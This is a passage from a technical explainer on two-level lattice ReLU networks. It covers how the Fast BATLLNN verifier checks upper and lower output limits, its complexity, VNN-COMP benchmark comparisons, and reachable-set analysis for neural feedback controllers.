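For example, take f(x) = max(min(x, 2 − x), −1) for x in [−2, 2]. It has three affine functions (x, 2 − x and −1) and two selector sets ({x, 2 − x} and {−1}), so N = 3 and M = 2. The output stays at −1 until x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls to 0 at x = 2, so its true range is [−1, 1].

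*AReN* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2019) introduced the architecture and built it from ordinary ReLU layers. The first layer computes all N affine functions. A selection layer, whose weight rows each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, then copies them to M small networks that each compute a minimum. Each of these networks has N inputs, so a selector set with fewer than N functions must be padded. Repeating one of its functions leaves the minimum unchanged, but padding with zeros could change it, since 0 might be smaller than every value in the group.

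The minimum of two numbers is (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2, and the maximum is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. Four ReLUs are enough to compute either, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) and |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). For more than two numbers, the network applies the same operation to pairs, then to pairs of the results, until one value remains. A network with several outputs is a set of single-output networks side by side, each with its own affine functions and selector sets.

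The TLL networks with N = M = 64 that Ferlez and colleagues tested have 16,384 neurons each, but the verifier can skip most of them because the 64 affine functions and 64 selector sets describe the output completely.

In an ordinary deep network, each affine piece comes from multiplying the weight matrices after deleting the inactive neurons. To list the pieces, a verifier must find which combinations of active neurons occur. In a TLL network, the rows of the first weight matrix give the candidate affine functions, and the output always equals one of them. An affine function used on several separate parts of the input space still needs only one row. This can save a lot of space. *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) constructs functions of one variable that are built from n affine functions but have, for large n, nearly n² pieces.

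### Why every continuous piecewise-affine function has this form

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-affine function, one that switches between finitely many affine functions without jumps. Ovchinnikov's *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions* proves that every such function on a convex domain has a max-min formula made from its own pieces, and the proof also gives the selector sets.

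Two different pieces are equal on a hyperplane, which is a point for one input and a line for two, unless they are parallel. These hyperplanes cut the domain into regions, and within each region the pieces stay in the same order from smallest to largest. For a region P, let S_P be the set of pieces that are at least as large as f on P. The piece that f uses on P is the smallest member of S_P there, so the minimum over S_P equals f on P.

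The formula takes the maximum of these minimums over all regions. It gives the right value on P if the minimum for any other region Q never exceeds f on P. This requires S_Q to contain a piece that lies at or below f on P. Since S_Q holds the pieces at or above f on Q, we must find one piece that is both at or below f on P and at or above f on Q.

Ovchinnikov proves by induction that one always exists, but a graph also shows why. Along the straight segment from a point p in P to a point q in Q, the graph of f starts and ends on the chord, the straight line that joins f(p) to f(q). If the piece in use at p has at least the chord's slope, it is at or above f(q) when extended to q, so it is the required piece. Otherwise f first drops below the chord and must return to it by q. The piece on which it first returns has a greater slope than the chord, so it lies below f at p and at or above f at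 q.

The argument works only if the whole segment lies inside the domain, so the domain must be convex. The pieces must also be linear. Ovchinnikov gives the example of a function that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and x² for x > 0. Since x² is never below 0, every combination of maximums and minimums of these two pieces is either 0 everywhere or x² everywhere, and neither equals the original function.

In the worked example, the pieces cross at x = −1 and x = 1. (The functions 2 − x and −1 also cross at x = 3, outside the domain.) To the left of −1, the output is −1, and the group of pieces at least that large is {−1, 2 − x}. In the other two regions, the group is {x, 2 − x}. The construction gives max(min(−1, 2 − x), min(x, 2 − x)). On [−2, 2], 2 − x is never negative, so the first minimum is always −1 and the formula simplifies to the original one.

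### Checking an upper limit

Suppose the requirement is that f(x) ≤ b for every x in an input set X. Fast BATLLNN allows X to be any convex polytope, a set described by linear inequalities, so the input set need not be a box. A maximum exceeds b if at least one of its terms does, and a minimum exceeds b only if all of its terms do. The requirement therefore fails exactly when

for some j, there is an x in X with ℓ_i(x) > b for every i in s_j.

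For a fixed j, this is a list of linear inequalities in x. Deciding whether they have a solution is a linear feasibility problem, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. The verifier solves one such problem for each of the M selector sets. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none of the problems has a solution, the requirement holds.

To prove that the example function is at most 1.5, the verifier first looks for an x with x > 1.5 and 2 − x > 1.5. The second inequality means x < 0.5, so there is no solution. The other selector set requires −1 > 1.5, which is also impossible, so the verifier returns "holds".

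Strict inequalities need an extra step because solvers work with "at least" instead of "more than". With b = 1, the inequalities x ≥ 1 and 2 − x ≥ 1 have the solution x = 1, but f(1) is exactly 1 and doesn't break the limit. When Fast BATLLNN finds a solution, it searches for another solution that satisfies the output inequalities strictly. This takes at most about N more linear programs per selector set, so the whole check needs on the order of M · N linear programs.

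A small change gives the exact maximum of f. For each selector set, a linear program maximizes a new variable t, subject to t ≤ ℓ_i(x) for every function in the set. In the example, the first set gives t = 1, at x = 1, and the second gives t = −1, so the maximum of f is the larger value, 1.

### Checking a lower limit

Now suppose that the requirement is f(x) ≥ a. A maximum is below a only if all of its terms are, and a minimum is below a if at least one of its terms is. This requirement fails exactly when

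there is an x in X for which every selector set contains a function with ℓ_i(x) < a.

A different function can be below *a* in each set, so the inequalities no longer form a few fixed lists. A verifier could choose one function from each set, check whether all the chosen functions can be below *a* at the same input, and repeat this for every combination. With two functions in each of 64 sets, it would have to solve 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) linear feasibility problems.

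Fast BATLLNN avoids this by dividing the input space into regions along the N hyperplanes where ℓ_i(x) = a. Within a region, each function stays on one side of a, so the verifier can test the whole region at once. If every selector set contains a function that is below a in a region, then f is below a throughout that region, and the requirement fails if the region overlaps X.

For the example function and a = 0, the boundaries are x = 0 and x = 2, and the constant −1 is below 0 everywhere:

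| Region | Functions below 0 | Does {x, 2 − x} contain one? | Does {−1} contain one? | Is f below 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | x and −1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 < x < 2 | −1 | no | yes | no |
| x > 2 | 2 − x and −1 | yes | yes | yes, but outside [−2, 2] |

The first region overlaps [−2, 2], so the answer is "violated", and x = −0.5 is a counterexample. With a = −1, the only function in the set {−1} is not below a in any region, so the verifier proves that f ≥ −1.

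Both versions of *Fast BATLLNN* derive the correct formula, but each contains an error that matters to anyone programming the test. The preprint (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) reverses the condition by counting a region as a violation if every function below a in that region belongs to some selector set. In the middle row of the table, the only function below 0 is −1, which belongs to {−1}, so this version would report a violation where f is positive. The text of the 2022 version states the test correctly, but its pseudocode returns "violated" when it finds a selector set with no function below a, which is the opposite of what the formula requires.

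The verifier finds the regions by starting in one and using linear programs to determine which hyperplanes it can cross to reach a neighbour. It sorts regions into levels by the number of hyperplanes that separate them from the start. Many processors can search a level in parallel, and the verifier can save memory by discarding each level once it has found the next. It adds the sides of X to the hyperplanes and skips any region outside X. It stops if it finds a violation, so refuting a false requirement can be much quicker than proving a true one.

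### How many regions there are

N hyperplanes in n dimensions create at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. For a fixed n, this bound grows like Nⁿ/n!. The number of regions doesn't depend on the selector sets, and testing one region covers every choice of functions that are all below a there. When n is small, the verifier therefore has far fewer regions to test than the 2⁶⁴ choices in the earlier example.

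*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives an earlier algorithm that handles any requirement made of linear inequalities on the outputs, including inequalities that compare outputs. The algorithm must determine which affine function is active, so it needs the order of all N functions. It cuts the input space wherever two of them are equal, which takes N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes per output. The network is affine on each resulting region, so one linear program can check each inequality there. A box-shaped requirement depends only on whether each function lies above or below a, so N hyperplanes are enough.

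These are the largest possible numbers of regions for a network with one output and N = 64:

| Input coordinates | 64 hyperplanes (lower limit only) | 2,016 hyperplanes (general requirement) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 2,017 |
| 2 | 2,081 | 2,033,137 |
| 5 | 8,303,633 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | about 1.8 × 10¹¹ | about 3.0 × 10²⁶ |

The last column somewhat overstates the real numbers, because the 2,016 hyperplanes all come from the same 64 functions and are not independent. In general, the number of regions is of order Nⁿ for Fast BATLLNN and N²ⁿ for the earlier algorithm. The bounds on running time are M · Nⁿ⁺³/n! for Fast BATLLNN and n · M · N²ⁿ⁺³/n! for the earlier algorithm, each multiplied by the time for one linear program. The linear programs are larger in the earlier algorithm.

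Both bounds are polynomial in the size of the network only when n is fixed. Neither is useful in practice for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs. The upper check avoids this problem because it doesn't count regions, and linear programs take polynomial time in any dimension.

No algorithm for the lower check is likely to avoid this difficulty, because the check can solve Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". To encode it, the network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and a value above 1/2 means true. The example clause becomes the selector set {1 − x_A, x_B, 1 − x_C}, in which a function is below 1/2 exactly when its part of the clause is true. The output then falls below 1/2 for some input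 exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause. With n variables, the hyperplanes cut the input box into 2ⁿ regions, one for each way of assigning the values.

If the network instead takes a minimum of maximums of affine functions, the lower limit becomes the easy one to compute, because a maximum of affine functions is convex and its lowest point on a convex set is easy to find. In *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023) use this form to compute the network's exact minimum, and an input that attains it, by solving one convex optimization problem. Their method requires a bounded convex input set and a technical condition on the problem, but doesn't limit the input dimension.

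A user who needs a limit on only one side can therefore choose the form that makes it easy. Having the same function in both forms would help with limits on both sides, but converting between them can make the formula much larger. Rewriting a maximum of M minimums as a minimum of maximums generally creates one group for each way of choosing one function from every selector set, which again gives up to 2ᴹ groups when each set has two functions.

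### Interval bounds on the same function

Interval analysis can't prove the upper limit of 1.5 in the worked example, even with exact rules for min and max. For x in [−2, 2], the function 2 − x lies in [0, 4], so the interval for min(x, 2 − x) is [−2, 2]. Taking the maximum with −1 gives [−1, 2]. This is the dependency problem again, because an output of 2 would require x = 2 and 2 − x ≥ 2 at once, which is impossible.

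The bounds get worse when the network builds min and max from ReLUs, for example as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). With a = x and b = 2 − x, the difference a − b is 2x − 2, which lies in [−6, 2], so its ReLU lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting this from [−2, 2] gives [−4, 2] for the minimum. If c is that minimum, then −1 − c lies in [−3, 3] and its ReLU lies in [0, 3]. Adding this to c gives [−4, 5] for max(c, −1).

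For the four-ReLU version in *AReN*, passing a box through each affine layer separately gives bounds of [−3, 5]. Merging consecutive affine layers first turns x + (2 − x) into the constant 2, which narrows the bounds to [−2, 2].

| Method | Bounds on f | Is f at most 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| TLL checks | [−1, 1] | holds |
| Intervals, with min and max as basic operations | [−1, 2] | unknown |
| Intervals, one ReLU per min or max | [−4, 5] | unknown |
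| Intervals, four ReLUs per min or max | [−3, 5] | unknown |
| The same, with affine layers merged | [−2, 2] | unknown |

A general verifier receives the network as ReLU layers, so its first box bounds look like those in the last three rows. It can still reach an exact answer by splitting cases, but it takes time to recover information that is explicit in the TLL formula.

### What a box-shaped requirement cannot express

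Fast BATLLNN verifies a network with m outputs by checking an upper and a lower limit on each output, so it runs up to 2m checks. Such limits cannot express some requirements, even if every check is exact.

If a network has outputs y₁ = x + 1 and y₂ = x for x in [0, 10], y₁ is always larger by exactly 1. Their exact ranges are [1, 11] and [0, 10], so the smallest box around the possible outputs contains the point (1, 10), where y₂ is far larger. Even the tightest possible limits on each output are therefore not enough to prove that y₁ > y₂. Checking a classifier's robustness involves the same kind of comparison between outputs.

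Splitting the input can help. Ferlez and colleagues also suggest using box-shaped requirements adaptively when a single one is not enough. If [0, 10] is cut into 11 equal pieces, each is less than 1 wide, and on every piece the lowest y₁ is above the highest y₂. The number of pieces needed grows quickly with more inputs or a smaller margin between the outputs.

The verifier could also check the difference y₁ − y₂ as a single output. In an ordinary network, it can merge the subtraction into the last affine layer, but here the result is no longer in TLL form. The difference does have a TLL form, since it is continuous and piecewise affine. Its pieces are differences between a function from the first output and one from the second, so there can be N² of them. The lower check then has to consider on the order of N²ⁿ regions and loses its advantage over the earlier algorithm, which accepts the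 comparison directly.

Fast BATLLNN also can't directly verify that the outputs stay out of a box. For example, a vehicle controller might be required never to brake and accelerate hard at the same time. Either output may be high on its own, so any separate limits on the two outputs that enforce the rule would also forbid safe outputs. Ferlez and colleagues leave such requirements to future work.

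### Converting an ordinary network

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-affine function, so it has an equivalent TLL network. *Lattice theory and algebraic models for deep convolutional learning* (2026) states this for deep ReLU networks. Ferlez and colleagues don't study how to find the equivalent network or how large it would be. They consider exchanging a ReLU network for a TLL one "very likely worth the cost" because verification is so fast afterwards, but they tested only networks that were in TLL form from the start, so their timings don't include conversion.

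Some small networks have very large TLL forms. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each time the function is applied again to its own output, the number of rises and falls doubles. Ten applications form a network with 20 ReLUs and 1,024 pieces, all with different affine functions, and twenty form one with 40 ReLUs and more than a million pieces. A TLL network needs a row for each piece. Ferlez and Shoukry make the same point about a known family of deep networks. Their bounds on the difficulty of verification are polynomial in the size of the TLL network, and they warn that this can hide how inefficiently the network represents its function.

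Networks with a single hidden layer can be hard to convert too. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking an upper limit on one output of such a network is coNP-hard when the number of inputs is not fixed. For a TLL network, the upper check takes polynomial time in any dimension, so a polynomial-time conversion would imply P = NP. Conversion might still be practical for networks with few inputs, but when the number of inputs is fixed, Ferlez and Shoukry can verify a network with one hidden layer in polynomial time without converting it, by using the hyperplanes on which its neurons switch on and off.

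*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives a conversion procedure for ReLU networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose outputs are clipped to that range. The procedure works through the possible states of the neurons and lists each affine piece with the region where the network uses it. This list can be exponentially larger than the network. For each region, the procedure then forms a selector set from the pieces that are at least as large as the active one throughout the region.

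The resulting formula can be wrong if the regions are too large. Preto and Finger show a function with five regions in which the line where the third and fifth pieces are equal crosses both the third and fifth regions. The third piece is then above the fifth in only part of the fifth region, so the selector set for that region omits the third piece. This makes the minimum for the fifth region too high in part of the third region, and the whole formula's output is too high there as well. Cutting the fifth region along the line fixes the error. Repeated cuts always produce a correct formula eventually, but each cut adds a region. Ovchinnikov's construction avoids the error by cutting along every such line from the start, which can produce on the order of N²ⁿ regions.

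For ordinary ReLU networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the running time of brute-force enumeration scales with input dimension nearly as well as possible. It suggests, among other workarounds, using architectures that are easy to verify by design. A designer can choose the TLL form before training, which makes conversion unnecessary. Ferlez, Sun and Shoukry (2020), in *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, do this for controllers, using a model of the system to choose a network large enough for the task.

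## Lattice-specific and general verifiers on the same benchmark, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Fast BATLLNN took 17 seconds to settle a set of queries that general verifiers could not finish in five minutes each. By 2022, several general verifiers running on GPUs could solve every lattice instance in a public competition, though Fast BATLLNN was still much faster.

### The 2021 scaling experiments

Ferlez and colleagues tested random single-output TLL networks on the input box where every coordinate ranges over [−2, 2]. Each requirement was a single random limit on the output. To choose it, they evaluated the network at 10,000 sampled inputs, doubled the width of the interval between the smallest and largest outputs, and drew a threshold from the widened interval. They made the threshold an upper or a lower limit with equal probability.

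Most requirements generated this way are false. Suppose the sampled outputs run from 0 to 4, so that thresholds run from −2 to 6. Half of the thresholds fall between 0 and 4, where the network has outputs on both sides and the requirement fails whether the coin flip selects "at most" or "at least". For a threshold outside that range, such as 5, "at most 5" probably holds, but "at least 5" fails at every sampled input. About three quarters of the requirements should be violated, and the rest need a proof.

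The first experiment varied the number of inputs from 1 to 30, with N = M = 64 and 20 networks for each number of inputs. Fast BATLLNN settled every query using 32 processor cores and a limit of 300 seconds. The median time rose with the number of inputs, but the longest times grew slowly.

This is much better than the worst case. In 30 dimensions, 64 hyperplanes can create more than 10¹⁸ regions, far too many to visit in five minutes. But only true lower limits require the program to visit every region that overlaps the input box. These should make up about one in eight of the requirements, or two or three in each group of 20. Ferlez and colleagues also suspect that their generator "saturates", so that beyond some dimension the networks need about the same amount of work on average. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how long a hard lower limit takes in 30 dimensions.

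In the second experiment, the networks had 15 inputs and N = M ranged from 16 to 512. Some queries now timed out, and this happened more often as N grew, except at N = 512. The exception is probably due to how the thresholds for that size were chosen. Sampling the N = 512 networks took too much memory, so Ferlez and colleagues reused the output ranges of the N = 256 networks.

### The comparison on 240 networks

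The comparison with general verifiers used 240 networks with two inputs, 30 at each of eight sizes from N = M = 8 to 64. The general verifiers were nnenum, which splits ReLU cases in parallel; PeregriNN, which uses linear programs to decide which ReLUs to split; and α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to the linear relaxations of α-CROWN. The time limit was again 300 seconds per query.

| Verifier | Queries settled, of 240 (4 cores) | Reported advantage of Fast BATLLNN, 4 cores | Reported advantage, 24 cores |
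|---|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 | | |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 times | 435 times |
| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 times | 500 times |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 times | 1,370 times |

Fast BATLLNN took 17 seconds for the whole set on four cores, or about 0.07 seconds per query. It was slightly slower on 24 cores, which Ferlez and colleagues attribute to fixed overhead.

The reported ratios seem to depend mostly on the time limit. At 300 seconds each, the 47 queries that nnenum failed to settle would account for 14,100 seconds, and 960 times 17 seconds is 16,320 seconds. If the ratio compares total running times, as these numbers suggest, then timeouts make up about 86% of nnenum's total and a similar or higher share for the other two programs. A longer limit could have raised the ratios without any of the programs becoming slower. On the queries it did settle, nnenum would have averaged roughly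 10 seconds, still more than 100 times Fast BATLLNN's average.

If three quarters of the requirements were violated, a program that found every counterexample but proved nothing would have settled about 180 of the 240 queries. Two of the general tools settled only slightly more than that, and α,β-CROWN settled fewer.

The comparison may have favoured Fast BATLLNN in several ways. Most of the general tools could not read a network with a parallel branch for each selector set, so Ferlez and colleagues flattened each network into an ordinary chain of layers. In the flattened version, every minimum network also receives the values selected for all the others and multiplies them by zero. In the largest networks, the first layer of the minimum networks has 8,192 ReLUs, each of which needs two of the 4,096 selected values. The flattened weight matrix for that layer has 33.5 million entries, of which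 only 16,384 are nonzero. Fast BATLLNN needs only 192 numbers for the 64 affine functions, plus the selector sets. Ferlez and colleagues call the flattening "highly sub-optimal" but found no other way to get the networks into most of the tools.

The hardware may also have affected the results. The experimental setup lists processor cores and memory but no graphics card, and α,β-CROWN relies mainly on matrix operations that run best on one. Unfamiliar settings were less likely to have hurt PeregriNN's results, since the same researchers wrote both PeregriNN and Fast BATLLNN.

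The networks had only two inputs, so Fast BATLLNN had few regions to check. Low dimension also helps some general verifiers, because splitting a square into small pieces takes much less computation than splitting a high-dimensional box. The networks were random, so the timings may not hold for trained TLL controllers.

### How VNN-COMP scores a verifier

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organizers run all the programs on rented cloud machines. Developers must choose the settings for their own tools before the final test instances become public. An instance consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit, and the time limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours.

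In the 2022 competition, a correct "holds" or "violated" earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 100 (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). The fastest tool on each instance received two extra points and the second fastest received one. In 2023, the organizers dropped the time bonus and raised the penalty to 150 points (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). An undecided instance scores nothing, so under the newer rules guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16.

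The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that answered "violated" must supply a counterexample, which the organizers run through the network. To allow for rounding errors, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a requirement that was true as written could count as violated. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule. The input must now lie exactly within the input set. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers no longer use that counterexample to penalize a tool that answered "holds".

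The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, the others get a proportional share, and the overall score is the sum over all benchmarks. Fast BATLLNN could enter only the lattice benchmark, so its maximum overall score was 100. It reached that maximum in both years it is listed, placing ninth of eleven tools in 2022 and last of seven in 2023. The overall ranking rewards tools that handle many kinds of network and is a very poor measure of performance on TLL networks.

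### TLL Verify Bench in 2022 and 2023

James Ferlez proposed the lattice benchmark, TLL Verify Bench. It takes its networks from the 240 used in 2021 and keeps the same input box and kind of random limit. Each year had 32 instances, which allows an average of up to 675 seconds each, more than twice the time limit in 2021. The general tools still received flattened networks, with up to 67 million parameters.

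The table separates counterexamples from proofs. A dash means that the tool did not enter the scored benchmark that year.

| Verifier | 2022: violated, of 21 | 2022: holds, of 11 | 2023: violated, of 17 | 2023: holds, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 21 | 11 | 17 | 15 |
| α,β-CROWN | 21 | 11 | 17 | 15 |
| MN-BaB | 21 | 11 | – | – |
| VeriNet | 21 | 11 | – | – |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 17 | 15 |
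| PeregriNN | 21 | 10 | – | – |
| PyRAT | – | – | 12 | 10 |
| Marabou | 15 | 4 | 17 | 5 |
| nnenum | 21 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| NNV | – | – | 16 | 1 |
| Debona | 19 | 0 | – | – |

Most of the difference between these tools is lost in the total number of instances solved, which counts proofs and counterexamples together. In 2022, nnenum solved 22 of the 32 instances, but only one by proof. In 2023, the organizers also ran that year's tools on the 2022 instances, and NNV found all 21 counterexamples but proved none of the 11 true requirements. According to the benchmark's description, which Brix and colleagues reproduce, the random limits favour requirements with counterexamples. The shares of violated requirements, 66% in 2022 and 53% in 2023, were lower than the three quarters expected from the sampling procedure, but still large enough for a tool that only searches for counterexamples to get a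 respectable score.

These counterexamples are often easy to find. If the threshold lies well inside the range of sampled outputs, a modest number of random inputs is likely to include a violation. Marabou found all 17 counterexamples in 2023, each in about a second or less after start-up. But attacking the network cannot prove that a requirement holds. CGDTest, a testing program based on gradient descent, found nine counterexamples in 2022, gave one wrong answer and ended with a score of 2.

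Even the true requirements often leave room for somewhat loose bounds, because their thresholds lie anywhere from just outside the sampled range to half its width beyond it. An exact method therefore has less of an advantage than it would if every threshold were close to the network's true maximum or minimum.

Every general verifier that solved all 32 instances in either year used a graphics card. PeregriNN solved 31 without one, on a machine with 64 virtual processors. Fast BATLLNN ran on a much weaker machine than its competitors did. In 2022 its machine had two virtual processors and no graphics card, while nearly all the other machine options cost around three dollars an hour.

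### How much of the speed advantage remains

In 2022, Fast BATLLNN was fastest or tied for fastest on all 32 instances. Müller and colleagues counted any time below one second as one second and treated differences of up to 0.2 seconds as ties. Under those rules, MN-BaB tied with it on 21 instances and α,β-CROWN on 12, so the bonus points don't measure how much faster it was.

The running times from 2023 give a better idea. These are five requirements that hold, from small networks to large ones, with times in seconds:

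| Instance number | Fast BATLLNN | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.08 | 1.82 | 2.93 |
| 14 | 0.16 | 1.87 | 3.09 |
| 18 | 0.02 | 10.9 | 5.50 |
| 24 | 0.03 | 18.9 | 44.9 |
| 31 | 0.63 | 16.9 | 72.8 |

On these instances Fast BATLLNN was between about 12 and 1,500 times faster. The largest ratios are unreliable because the organizers subtracted each program's start-up time, which left Fast BATLLNN with times of only a few hundredths of a second. Start-up took 0.3 seconds for Fast BATLLNN, 3.6 for NeuralSAT and 5.7 for α,β-CROWN. If a user restarted the program for every query, the ratios on easy instances would depend mostly on these start-up times.

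These ratios aren't directly comparable to the factor of 1,800 that Ferlez and colleagues reported for α,β-CROWN, because timeouts probably dominated that figure and α,β-CROWN had none on this benchmark in 2023. The gap in the number of queries settled has disappeared, but Fast BATLLNN is still often ten to several hundred times faster, even though it ran on weaker hardware.

The general tools may have caught up for several reasons, including graphics cards, longer time limits, better algorithms and settings chosen by their own developers. The results don't separate the effects of these, but they suggest that extra time and processors were not enough, since nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors with the longer limits and still proved almost no requirements. It settled 80% of the queries in 2021, 69% in 2022 and 56% in 2023. This decline roughly follows the falling share of violated requirements,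 so it doesn't mean that nnenum got worse.

VNN-COMP still included the lattice benchmark in 2026, under the name of its 2023 version. None of the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list was specific to lattice networks, so the 2026 results cannot be used to check whether the gap in running time had narrowed further. Ten of the 13 ran on machines with graphics cards, compared with two of seven in 2023. α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark and won overall.

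The remaining gap hardly matters for a single query, since a user can wait 19 seconds for a proof. Fast BATLLNN was designed for cases where another program calls the verifier many times, for example to check a controller step by step. Ten thousand queries take about 28 hours at 10 seconds each, but about 17 minutes at 0.1 seconds each. It is unclear whether the ratio would be similar for controllers with more inputs, because every network in TLL Verify Bench has two inputs.

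## Neural controllers in a feedback loop

A neural controller reads the state of a system, such as the position and velocity of a vehicle, and outputs a command. The command changes the state, which the controller reads again at the next step. To prove that the vehicle never hits an obstacle, a verifier has to bound the set of states the vehicle can reach after one step, use that bound as the input set for the next step, and so on. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with α,β-CROWN. The user merges the controller and the equations of motion into one function from the current state to the next. The verifier then computes a box around that function's outputs, and the user repeats the calculation from the new box.

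The method in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) calls a network verifier once per time step, so covering three seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds takes 300 calls. A designer who changes the controller has to repeat the calls.

Feedback can also loosen the bounds. Suppose the next state is x + u, the controller outputs u = −x/2, and x starts in [−1, 1]. Every step halves the state, so the true range after one step is [−0.5, 0.5]. A verifier that keeps only the controller's output box, [−0.5, 0.5], adds it to [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the state is within 0.001 of zero, but the computed bounds are about ±58. Jafarpour and colleagues point out that this approach treats the controller as an adversary that can choose the worst command in its range regardless of the state.

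They avoid this by bounding the controller's output with linear functions of the state, as CROWN does, and substituting these into the equations of motion before taking any worst case. In the example, x and −x/2 then combine into x/2. They prove that, for linear systems, the resulting boxes are never looser than those that treat the two effects separately. They tested the approach on vehicle platoons with up to 200 state variables.

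### Exact reachable sets for lattice controllers

Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, study linear systems

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t,

with n state variables and m commands, where a TLL controller μ computes u_t = μ(x_t). If the current states fill a polytope X_t, the next states are the points Ax + Bμ(x) for all x in X_t.

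In a region where each output of the controller uses a single affine function, μ(x) equals Kx + k for some matrix K and vector k. The next state is then (A + BK)x + Bk, which is affine in x, so the part of X_t in that region moves to another polytope. The exact reachable set is the union of these polytopes. To find the regions, Ferlez and Shoukry use their earlier algorithm, which cuts the space wherever two affine functions of the same output are equal. This gives at most on the order of mⁿN²ⁿ/n! polytopes, which is polynomial in the size of the network when n is fixed.

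The computing time is also polynomial for fixed n, but the exponents are large. Describing one polytope by its inequalities can take on the order of (mN)^(2^(n+1)) operations. For a single command, this is N⁸ with two state variables and N¹⁶ with three. Each polytope also becomes a starting set for the next step. With N = 8 and two state variables, 28 lines cut the plane into at most 407 regions, so three steps could produce up to 407³ (about 67 million) polytopes.

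Computing only a box around the next states avoids both problems. Two linear programs per state variable give the smallest box around each polytope. The verifier then merges these boxes into one and starts the next step from it. It must still visit every region.

### L-TLLBox

L-TLLBox, the practical algorithm in the same paper, avoids listing the regions by calling Fast BATLLNN. It starts with a cube that contains all the current states and finds a box around the controller's output on that cube. Fast BATLLNN only checks whether the output stays within given limits, so L-TLLBox finds the ends of the output box by binary search.

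If the output box is narrow enough, the command is nearly constant on the cube, so L-TLLBox computes a box around Ax and adds the effect of the possible commands. Otherwise, it halves every edge of the cube and repeats the procedure on each of the 2ⁿ smaller cubes. Finally, it merges the results into one box.

The error depends on the width of the output box. If the command varies by at most δ on a cube, each side of the resulting box overshoots by at most ‖B‖δ, where ‖B‖ measures how much B can amplify a command. Cutting the cubes until δ is at most ε/‖B‖ therefore brings every side to within ε of the corresponding side of the smallest possible box.

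The function from the earlier lattice example, f(x) = max(min(x, 2 − x), −1), can serve as a controller. The state x starts in [−2, 2], and the next state is x − f(x). This equals x + 1 when x is below −1, is 0 when x is between −1 and 1, and equals 2x − 2 when x is above 1, so the true range of the next state is [−1, 2].

| Equal pieces of [−2, 2] | Widest output box of the controller | Bounds on the next state |
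|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | [−3, 3] |
| 2 | 1 | [−2, 2] |
| 4 | 1 | [−1, 2] |

The controller always outputs −1 on the quarter [−2, −1], so L-TLLBox stops cutting there however small ε is. The output still varies by 1 on the other three quarters, so for a small ε, L-TLLBox would keep cutting them even though its bounds are already exact.

Another method in the paper cuts the state set into equal cubes, sized according to the controller's Lipschitz constant. For a TLL network, a bound on this constant is easy to compute from the slopes of its affine functions, and the bound is exact if the network uses all of those functions. But the steepest part of the controller determines the size of the cubes everywhere. A controller whose output has many steep but tiny rises and falls would need very small cubes, while L-TLLBox might not have to cut at all, because the output stays in a narrow box.

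Ferlez and Shoukry compared L-TLLBox with NNV, a general reachability tool, on 40 networks from TLL Verify Bench, ten at each of the sizes N = M = 8, 16, 24 and 32. All the networks had two state variables and one command. Each controlled a randomly generated linear system for three steps, starting from a random polytope. Both tools had one processor core and four days per problem.

L-TLLBox solved all 40 problems. NNV solved the ten smallest and one of size 16, and ran out of time on the other 29. On the 11 problems that both solved, L-TLLBox was between 32 and 5,392 times faster. The largest ratio came from the network of size 16, which took L-TLLBox 25 seconds and NNV 139,000 seconds (almost 39 hours). The final boxes from L-TLLBox had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so they were sometimes looser. Since the controllers and systems were random, the experiment gives little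 evidence about controllers trained to stabilize a particular system, or about runs much longer than three steps.

### A safe system that a box cannot prove safe

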